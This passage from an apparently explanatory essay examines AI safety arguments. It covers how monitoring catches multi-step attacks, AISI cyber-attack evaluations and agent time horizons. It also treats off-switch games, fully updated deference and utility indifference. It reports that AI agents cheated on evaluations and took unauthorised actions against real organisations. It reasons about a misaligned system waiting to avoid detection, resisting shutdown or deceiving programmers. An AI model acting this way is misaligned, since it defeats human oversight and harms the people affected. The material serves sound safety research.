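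The chance of detection needs a separate term. If monitors catch each step with probability q, the chance of completing n steps becomes (p(1 − q))ⁿ. With q at 2%, even a system that makes no mistakes (p = 1) gets through 50 steps only 36% of the time. But a hostile system takes the weakest route, as in the example of the leaked file, and if one route has only ten steps, it gets through 82% of the time. Showing that the monitors are good enough therefore requires a control argument, not just the length of one imagined plan.

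### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test, "The Last Ones", that resembles the long plan the argument describes. An AI model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results from April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. The company's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first AI model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the earlier version was an internal checkpoint,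 a snapshot saved during development, and that the later one was much stronger.

If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 runs in 10 would imply a success rate of 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%, per step. Finishing 6 in 10 would imply about 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the completion rate.

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65%, which corresponds to between 91.9% and 98.7% per step. For 6 successes, it is 26% to 88%, or between 95.9% and 99.6% per step. If the two versions were equally good, their numbers of finished runs would still differ by at least three about a quarter of the time.

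Later tests make it harder to dismiss the April result as luck. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It listed four publicly released models that had already finished the exercise, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished in 1 of 10.

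These results can also be used to check the formula. If a run ends at its first failure, the per-step rate implied by the finished runs can be used to predict how many steps an average run will complete.

| AI model | Runs finished | Implied success per step | Average steps predicted | Average steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 93.1% | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 96.3% | 18 | 22 |
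| Leading US models, July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 98.4% and 98.9% | 25 to 27 | 28.5 |

The runs got further than the formula predicts in every row. With so few runs, chance could explain any one of these gaps, but they are all in the same direction. Claude Opus 4.6 also fits the pattern. With an average of 16 steps, it should have finished about two runs in ten, but it finished none.

A likely explanation is that the later steps are harder. TechInformed notes that they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. AI models also tend to stall at particular points. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI could not tell from such stalls whether a model lacks the skill for that step or the ability to keep a long operation going.

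This matters for the safety argument because a few hard steps may provide nearly all of the protection. Suppose an agent gets each of 30 of the 32 steps right 99.9% of the time and each of the other two only 55% of the time. It finishes about 29% of its runs, much like Mythos Preview in April, although none of its steps has a success rate near 96.3%. If it then learns to do the two hard steps as well as the rest, it finishes 97% of its runs, so a developer who relies on the number of steps is counting 30 that provide almost no protection.

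The completion rate also depends on how much computing the testers pay for. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the cap, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. But the exercise was easier than a real attack, because the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore help show whether a long plan breaks down through the system's own errors, but not whether anyone would have noticed the attack.

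AISI has since built a harder exercise, described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). The simulated network has stronger security, and AISI did not plant a route through it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve it in any run.

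A setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, so they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is flawless. But a developer could hardly argue from these runs that a long plan is bound to fail. The jump from no successes to all successes is also less strange than it looks, because a small change in the per-step success rate p makes a large difference to pⁿ when n is large. Over 100 steps, a 95% success rate per step gives a 0.6% chance of completing the plan, while 99.9% per step gives a 90% chance.

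### The half-life of an AI agent

Counting steps is awkward because people can divide the same task into ten steps or a hundred. Measuring tasks by the time they take a human avoids this problem. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates an AI agent's *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

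Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple formula for how success falls off. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as the half-life:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

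Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also fixes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.322. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

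Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the task, and that AI agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. These are the premises of the long-plan argument, so a good fit would have supported it for the agents of that time.

Ord's formula did not fit a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figures for its time horizon were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 0.09. From the 50% horizon, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, so Opus 4.5 was much less reliable on short tasks than predicted.

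Compounding the errors from short tasks can also make an agent look less capable of long tasks than it is, which is the more worrying error for a safety argument. Suppose an evaluator had tested Opus 4.5 only on short tasks, found that it succeeded 80% of the time at 27 minutes, and used the formula to predict its success rate at 4 hours 49 minutes. The prediction would have been about 9%, whereas METR's figure was 50%.

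Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the formula:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has kept going. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. For humans he found about 0.37. The differences are largest for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon:

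| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A developer who assumed a constant rate would estimate the chance of success on a task ten times the horizon at one in a thousand. With k at 0.6, the chance is about one in sixteen. That may still be small for a single attempt, but it is too high to call a plan almost certain to fail.

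Even the revised formula doesn't quite fit Opus 4.5. With k at 0.6, its 80% horizon should have been about 44 minutes, but fitting METR's two figures takes a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected Hamilton to find a more human-like k for this model and was puzzled that it was close to that of other AI agents. He suspected noise, since there is little data on any single model. The stronger evidence against a constant rate is that every model's k fell below 1.

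The data also don't settle how agents perform at the extremes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but Hamilton's estimate of the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time is one twentieth of METR's. Ord concluded that nobody knows how these agents perform at that level of reliability.

AISI had a related problem with its shorter cyber tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, so AISI could not determine how quickly its reliability would fall on longer tasks. The long-plan argument depends on reliability falling as tasks get longer, and Mythos Preview's had not started to fall on these six.

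### Retries and recovery

Hamilton's result shows that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, but not why. One possible reason is that some tasks are harder than others. Attempts at hard tasks tend to fail early, so the attempts still running after an hour are mostly at easier ones. As Ord pointed out in 2025, the combined failure rate would then fall even if the rate within each task never changed.

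Calculating a plan's chance of success from the average success rate per step can give too low a figure when some plans are harder than others. Suppose half of the available 50-step plans have a success rate of 99.9% per step and the other half 90%. The easy plans succeed 95% of the time and the hard ones 0.5%, so a plan picked at random succeeds about 48% of the time. Using the average per-step rate of 95% for every plan would give only 8%. An agent that can tell the easy plans from the hard ones can choose the easy ones and succeed more often.

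The other possible reason is that agents recover from their mistakes. In the formula pⁿ, one failed step ends the plan, but a person whose password is rejected can try another one. If an agent can attempt each step twice, and the attempts are independent, a 95% success rate per step rises to 99.75%. Over 50 steps, the chance of success then rises from 8% to 88%. With three attempts per step, it exceeds 99%.

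Even imperfect recovery makes a large difference. If the agent notices 80% of its failures and can retry each of those once, it completes the plan 55% of the time. An agent that never recovers but can restart the whole plan also has a 55% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts, and a 91% chance in thirty.

So the long-plan argument works only if the agent cannot undo a failed step or try it again. This is sometimes true, as when a bank freezes an account after one suspicious transfer or a guard shuts the agent down. But then the protection comes from the bank or the guard, and the developer has to show that they respond to the first error. If they do, a higher p still helps the agent, but extra attempts don't.

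### Whether clumsy attempts will come first

A related claim is that AI systems will eventually become competent enough to carry out a long harmful plan, but less competent systems will try first and fail, which will give people time to respond. This claim also depends on AI systems making errors, because the errors that stop the early plans are what warn people.

Events in 2026 support part of this claim. In July, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on.

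Such incidents can also change how a developer judges risk. In the system card describing its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

These cases show that AI systems sometimes misbehave where people can see it, but they are weaker evidence that a system with a long-term harmful goal would do the same. Cheating on a test only helps while the test lasts, so an agent that wants a high score has no reason to hold back. But if an agent could still get what it wants next year, it has a reason to wait, because its developers may retrain it or shut it down after a failed attempt.

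A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V what the system gains from success, and C what it loses from failure. If it can refrain at no cost, an attempt is worthwhile only when

s × V > (1 − s) × C

If the system would lose nine times as much from failure as it would gain from success, it should wait until its chance of success, s, is above 90%. Systems that attempt the plan as soon as they have an 8% chance will fail about 11 or 12 times for every success, which gives people plenty of warning. A system that waits for 90% will succeed on its first attempt nine times out of ten, with no earlier failure to warn people. If a flawless system can expect a route that is certain to succeed to open later, and it loses nothing by waiting, it will give no warning through failed attempts.

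Waiting can sometimes reduce a system's chance of success. For example, a model may expect its developer to replace it within months, perhaps with a successor that has different goals. An 8% chance now could then be its best option, and a flawless system would take it. The early-warning argument therefore still applies to systems whose chances would get worse if they waited. But to rely on it, a developer would have to know the system's goals and expectations, which are hard to establish when the system may be hiding its goals.

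Other systems could also provide the warning. A patient system can't prevent a less patient, similarly built one from making a clumsy attempt that exposes the problem in both. This is probably the strongest argument for expecting some warning, but it only works if the two systems have similar goals and people draw the right conclusion. If developers respond by training a model not to repeat the attempts they caught, they may remove its harmful goal or teach it to act only when it is unlikely to get caught.

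In the second case, the incidents would stop but the danger would remain. A developer would then learn as little from a year without a failed attempt as from a test the model fails when it may be sandbagging.

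## The proof that an uncertain robot lets itself be switched off

A safety argument can also start from a system's goals instead of its mistakes. A system with a goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it's turned off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Russell and three co-authors looked for a kind of goal that would remove this reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever a particular human wants but isn't sure what that is. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a robot does best by leaving its off switch alone.

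The proof shows that the robot lets itself be switched off under the intended-goal reading, and one of its premises is that the robot makes no mistakes. It gives no assurance under the hostile reading, because a robot that only wanted paperclips would have no reason to treat a human's decision as evidence about what it should do.

### The game and the theorem

The robot is considering an action. Let U be the action's value to the human, on a scale where shutting the robot down counts as zero. The human knows U but can't simply write it down, so the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

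- *Act.* The robot bypasses the human, for example by disabling the switch, and takes the action. The payoff is U.
- *Defer.* The robot proposes the action and waits. If the human allows it, the payoff is U. If she switches the robot off, the payoff is 0.
- *Switch itself off.* The payoff is 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's goal is to benefit the human. The theorem also assumes that the human is rational, meaning she allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative.

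The proof splits the robot's expectations into two parts. Let B be the expected benefit from cases where the action is good, which is the probability that U is positive times its average value in those cases. Let L be the expected loss from cases where the action is bad, calculated the same way and written as a positive number. The proof then takes three steps.

1. If the robot acts, it gets the good cases and the bad ones, so acting is worth B − L. Switching itself off is worth 0.
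2. If it defers, the human allows the good cases and stops the bad ones, so deferring is worth B.
3. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by B. Neither number can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both numbers are positive and deferring is strictly best.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing, and deferring could never beat the better of its other two options. The robot therefore has a reason to let a person turn it off that does not apply to a power cut.

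### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the theorem with a personal assistant called Rob, who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Neth (2025) works through the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a critique of the theorem. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so if Rob could only book or do nothing, he would book.

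If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will want the hotel, and its average value in those cases is 30. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18. This is 8 more than booking outright, because there is a 40% chance that the booking would be bad for Alice, by 20 on average, and asking lets her prevent that expected loss of 0.4 × 20.

Rob still has a reason to ask when he is fairly sure of the answer, but a weaker one. Suppose the value lies between −10 and 90, so that Rob is 90% confident that Alice wants the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, so Rob gains half a point by deferring. If the time and annoyance of answering outweigh that gain for Alice, he should book without asking.

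### When the robot knows the answer

If Rob has full knowledge, he knows that the booking is worth exactly +30 to Alice. Booking is worth 30, and so is deferring, because she is certain to agree. The theorem still holds, but only as a tie, which is too weak for a safety argument because disabling the switch and booking is now also one of the best policies.

Any small disadvantage to asking breaks the tie. If Alice wrongly refuses 5% of the time, deferring is worth 0.95 × 30, or 28.5, so Rob books without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that for a robot certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add that if communicating lowers the payoff, a certain robot never defers, even to a rational human.

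Full knowledge here includes the facts of Alice's situation as well as her tastes. Rob may know exactly how she weighs comfort against price and still not know that she has cancelled her trip. He would then be unsure about U and have a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this point to argue against the idea that a robot with the right goal needs no off switch. A robot that lacks one important fact may choose something its owner knows to be disastrous.

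If Rob knows everything relevant and wants what Alice wants, his refusal to defer does her no harm, because he books a hotel that she would have been wrong to turn down. A robot that is certain but mistaken is dangerous, because it makes the same calculation and also refuses to defer. The off switch is meant for that kind of robot, but the theorem gives it no reason to let itself be switched off.

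### How many human errors the proof can stand

Real people make mistakes even when the robot is uncertain. Suppose Alice's answer comes out wrong with probability e, whether because she misjudges or because Rob mishears her. Deferring then gives Rob only a share 1 − e of the benefit and lets through a share e of the loss:

value of deferring = (1 − e) × B − e × L

This beats acting, which is worth B − L, as long as

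e < L / (B + L)

In the first hotel example, B is 18 and L is 8, so Rob defers to Alice unless her answers are wrong more than about 31% of the time. In the second, B is 40.5 and L is 0.5, and the limit falls to about 1.2%. If Alice is wrong 5% of the time, Rob still defers in the first example but no longer does in the second.

| What Rob believes about the booking | Book outright | Defer, no errors | Defer, 5% errors | What Rob does, given the errors |
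|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 | Defers |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.45 | Books |
| Exactly +30 | 30 | 30 | 28.5 | Books |
| Exactly −20 | −20 | 0 | −1 | Switches himself off |

Neth points out that such a limit exists for any error rate above zero, so Rob can be confident enough to ignore Alice however rarely she makes mistakes.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human's reliability differ between good and bad actions. If she stops a share c of the bad actions and wrongly refuses a share f of the good ones, their formula implies that deferring beats acting when

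c × L > f × B

With the numbers from the second hotel example, the robot still asks a human who never refuses a good plan and stops only one bad plan in ten, because stopping bad plans gains 0.05 and no good plans are lost. It does not ask a human who stops every bad plan but also refuses 2% of the good ones, because stopping bad plans then gains 0.5 and refusing good ones loses 0.81. The robot therefore tolerates a lax overseer and bypasses a strict one. This is awkward for safety, because people who oversee a dangerous system are supposed to stop it when in doubt.

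Errors do less damage if they are confined to close calls. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who is "noisily rational", meaning that the less is at stake, the more likely she is to choose wrongly. In their formula, she allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a noisier human. Take β = 5 in the second hotel example. Alice is then wrong about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake, but only about 0.2% of the time when 30 are. Over the whole range she makes the wrong choice in about 6% of cases, which is more than the 5% that made Rob stop asking in the table. But the errors cost so little that deferring is still worth about 40.2, against 40 for booking.

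To use the theorem, a developer would therefore need to know how often the robot's human overseers are wrong, in which direction, and how much is at stake when they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that some robots should not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

### Keeping the robot uncertain

The robot defers because it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of adding more uncertainty in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what the human wants. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful. The human got the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

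A flawless robot is exactly as uncertain as its evidence justifies, so it has no extra uncertainty to keep it safe. As its evidence improves, it becomes less uncertain and has less incentive to defer to humans.

The opposite mistake is to build a robot with too little uncertainty. In the signalling-game paper, Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's tastes from 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. The robot sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods that keep track of uncertainty. It never deferred when it worked from a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, because it then behaved as if it had full knowledge, however poor the estimate.

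Common training methods may also make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer without letting them say that the two can't be compared. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) notes that someone forced to choose may choose differently the next time. The robot counts this inconsistency as error, which gives it less reason to defer.

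### A robot that doubts its own reasoning

The theorem depends on the robot valuing information, and Neth argues that this takes more competence than it seems to. The standard result about free information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability after learning something. If either assumption fails, refusing to learn can be rational.

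For example, suppose Rob will hear Alice's answer and make up his own mind, but thinks he has a 2% chance of drawing the opposite of the right conclusion. In the second hotel example, listening to her is then worth 40.5 − 0.02 × 41, or 39.68. Booking without listening is worth 40, so Rob would rather not hear the answer. The arithmetic is the same as when Alice makes the errors.

Neth gives two reasons to expect such doubts. No known method can do exact updating quickly for every large problem, so real systems will only approximate it. And an advanced robot would know that it is a physical machine whose updating could go wrong. He adds that designers may choose other decision rules, such as ones that give extra weight to the worst outcome, and robots that follow these rules sometimes avoid information too.

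Flawless reasoning therefore supports deference, but a robot with full knowledge would have no incentive to defer. A safety proof that holds for a perfect reasoner may fail for a slightly worse one, which is the failure on scaling down that Garrabrant described. To be certain of updating correctly, the robot would have to make no mistakes, know that it makes none, and have enough computing power for the problem.

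This objection is weaker if the off switch works mechanically. If Alice's refusal cuts the power, Rob doesn't have to interpret it, so his doubts about his own updating don't matter. Neth accepts that the answer depends on the game's setup. His other objection, about misleading answers, is just as strong with a mechanical switch.

Rob can also be willing to learn from Alice without deferring to her. Suppose 2% of her answers are misleading. Rob would be glad to hear her answer, but he would book the hotel whatever she said, so her refusal would not work as an off switch. If she refuses, there is still about a 16% chance that she really wants the hotel. Rob expects to gain 45 if she does and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking is worth about 2.8 on average.

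Neth's most serious complaint is about Rob's starting beliefs. The theorem was appealing because the robot would defer even if designers specified human preferences incorrectly. But if answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs, and Neth expects those to be as hard to specify correctly as preferences. If the beliefs are strange and the action is permanent, failing to ask even once may cause lasting harm. Russell's example of a permanent action is a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky orange.

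Neth's cases refute the claim that an uncertain robot will always defer, but they don't show that robots would often refuse. Neth argues that misleading answers are common. In the first hotel example, though, Alice's answers would have to be wrong almost a third of the time before Rob stopped asking. The counterexamples still matter because Russell presented the theorem as a step towards provably beneficial AI.

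### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but still assumed that the human is rational and shares the AI's goal. They found that the best joint plan can require the AI to avoid shutdown.

In their File Deletion Game, a human wants an AI assistant to run some code that deletes files. Her computer has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The code is either the legacy kind, made for version 1.0, or the modern kind, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

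| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The pair also gets the +3 for legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have blocked if asked, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only best plan, so two flawless partners with the same goal would follow it. If bypassing the human counts as the harm, the bound for the intended goal fails here even though nobody has made a mistake.

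The extremes are simpler. If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, at least one best plan has the assistant always wait. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, at least one best plan has it never wait. The second result extends the earlier finding about full knowledge, because the assistant only has to know as much as the person with the switch, not every fact. This is also the situation in which people worry most about AI systems.

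If the assistant can tell the human which kind of code it has, she can allow the two good combinations and block the two bad ones, for a payoff of 2. Always waiting is then a best plan again. But if she can tell the assistant which version she has, the assistant can make the same decision alone, and never waiting is also a best plan. A designer who wanted the assistant to wait would have to control what each can tell the other.

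Giving the human more of the missing information, but not all of it, can also make the assistant wait less often. In another version of the game, a human who sees only the first digit of her version number gets an assistant that always waits. If she can see the full number, the assistant's best plan is to run one kind of code without asking, and the payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra knowledge makes new combinations of decisions possible, and the best of them requires less waiting. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

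Inside the game, a plan with the highest payoff can't be bad for the human, because the payoff is everything she cares about. But Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may capture only part of what a person wants, and an assistant that bypasses her to maximise it may act against other things she wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on their game but gives the assistant goals that reward deference directly.

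### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game lasts one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named the reliance on a single source as an important limitation. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for the result, alongside a robot with well-calibrated uncertainty and a human who is rational enough.

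In the first hotel example, suppose Rob can work out exactly what Alice wants from the records of her past bookings. Reading them and then deciding is worth 18, the same as asking Alice if she never makes mistakes. If her answers are wrong 5% of the time, asking is worth only 16.7, so Rob reads the records instead of asking her.

Eliezer Yudkowsky generalised this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by his organisation, MIRI, to CHAI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. The objection concerns whether uncertainty can make an AI *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept correction or shutdown.

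Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gives some probability to each of three possible goals and believes that humans know which one is right. In an example with invented numbers, each goal is equally likely, and the AI would score 100 by pursuing the right one and 0 by pursuing a wrong one. If humans shut it down and pursued the right goal themselves, they would score 60.

| What the AI does | Expected score |
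|---|---|
| Picks one goal and pursues it now | 33 |
| Accepts shutdown and leaves the rest to humans | 60 |
| Studies humans until it knows the right goal, then pursues it | 95, after some delay |

If the AI had only the first two options, it would accept shutdown. But the third option is better than both, and it requires the AI to stay switched on. Once the AI has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start, while it is still uncertain.

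An obvious fix, making the AI unable to learn the right goal by watching people, would also remove its reason to defer, because it would learn nothing about the goal from seeing a human reach for the switch. An AI that can never resolve its uncertainty will pursue whatever does best on average across the goals it considers possible, which amounts to having a single fixed goal.

The objection matters most when the right goal isn't among those the AI considers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It is uncertain about human preferences and may want to learn more about them, but nothing it learns will make it doubt that it should make paperclips, because it assigned zero probability to that goal being wrong.

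The researcher Ivan Vendrov replied that this mixes two problems. Everybody who favours the approach agrees that the AI must give some probability to the true human goal, so leaving that goal out is a separate mistake. Suppose the AI includes that goal but refuses shutdown because it expects to serve the goal better by staying on. If it is right, shutting it down would be bad by the humans' own standards. Otherwise, it has a false belief, and more capable systems should have fewer of those.

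With the invented numbers, people would get 95 with the AI running and 60 without it, so they should want it to run. Vendrov admits that a capable AI could still hold false beliefs, for instance because developers select systems more for getting results than for seeing the truth. He also does not claim that uncertainty about goals is a promising approach overall. Much of the difficulty shifts to choosing the AI's starting beliefs.

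His reply works for an AI that is flawless and has the right goal on its list. Such an AI can still be wrong in a particular case, since its evidence may mislead it, but it would not refuse shutdown more often than the evidence justified. But an AI's owners can't tell from the outside whether it is refusing shutdown because it understands them better than they understand themselves or because the true goal was never on its list, which is why they want the switch.

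In a comment on Vendrov's post, Paul Christiano explains why the dispute matters. Uncertainty does not keep an AI corrigible after it has taken in all the evidence, so somebody must still design a learning procedure that ends up with the right answer. Many researchers expect that to be very hard and had hoped that corrigibility would make it unnecessary, since an AI that accepts correction can have a flawed goal and still be safe. Christiano takes the objection to show that uncertainty alone can't remove the need for such a procedure.

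That conclusion leaves room for the off-switch theorem to be useful. Christiano notes that someone could remain optimistic because the AI will take a long time to learn everything. He reports that Russell thinks cognitive science may keep improving the AI's starting beliefs fast enough for people to be content with it acting on its best guess. While the AI still has things to learn from people, uncertainty can give it a reason to ask them. How long that lasts depends on how quickly it learns and whether it has to learn from the people who control the switch.

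Vendrov and Yudkowsky can therefore both be right. Vendrov shows that an AI that started with suitable beliefs need not be failing when it refuses shutdown, and Yudkowsky shows that without such beliefs, its uncertainty doesn't protect people. The second point matters more for a safety argument, because an argument that requires the goal to be nearly right already can't also be the safeguard against a wrong goal. Christiano thinks an AI might instead learn to value accepting correction for its own sake. In their paper on uncertainty and incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues take a more formal approach and give a shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task.

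## Goals designed so that the best plan is to accept shutdown

Designers could also build acceptance of shutdown into a system's goal, so that acceptance does not depend on the system being uncertain about what people want. They would choose a goal and prove that every best policy for it accepts shutdown. Under the intended-goal reading, assuming the system makes no mistakes helps the argument, because a flawless system always follows one of the policies the proof covers.

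Greater skill also brings a real system closer to those policies. Suppose that whenever the system resists shutdown, it gives up at least Δ points on its own goal, and that its policy scores δ points below the best one on average. Then

P(the system resists) ≤ δ / Δ

If Δ is 5, a system that loses 1 point on average resists in at most 20% of runs, one that loses 0.1 points resists in at most 2%, and a flawless one never resists. By contrast, every improvement in the system weakens an inability argument.

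This reasoning fails if Δ is zero, because resisting shutdown then scores the same as accepting it, and a flawless system may do either. It also applies only to a system that has the goal in question, so it gives no protection under the hostile reading. Designers therefore have to find a goal with a positive Δ and then get a system to pursue it.

### Setting the payoff for shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed five requirements for the goal of an agent with a shutdown button. The goal must:

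- give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button;
- give it no reason to prevent the press;
- give it no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it;
- give it a reason to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise have it pursue its normal task.

They knew of no goal that met all five conditions. They used the button as a simple model of correction in general, and did not expect engineers to attach literal buttons to advanced AI.

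In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent is scored on its normal goal. If they do, the agent receives a fixed payoff, c, for shutting down.

For example, suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. The agent can deceive the programmers and cut that chance to 10%, or alarm them and raise it to 90%. Either takes effort away from its work, which is then worth only 9. Its expected scores depend on c:

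| Payoff for shutting down | Work normally | Deceive the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the payoff for shutdown is 0, the agent deceives people to stay on, and if it is 20, the agent alarms them so that they switch it off. Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough payoff always makes it worthwhile to manipulate people into leaving the agent on, and a high enough payoff makes it worthwhile to manipulate them into switching it off. They consider a high payoff potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

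In this simple model, setting c to the highest score the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, which is 10 in the example, avoids both problems. The agent then expects the same score whether it is shut down or carries on. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, developed this approach, which is called utility indifference.

### Why an indifferent agent neglects its off switch

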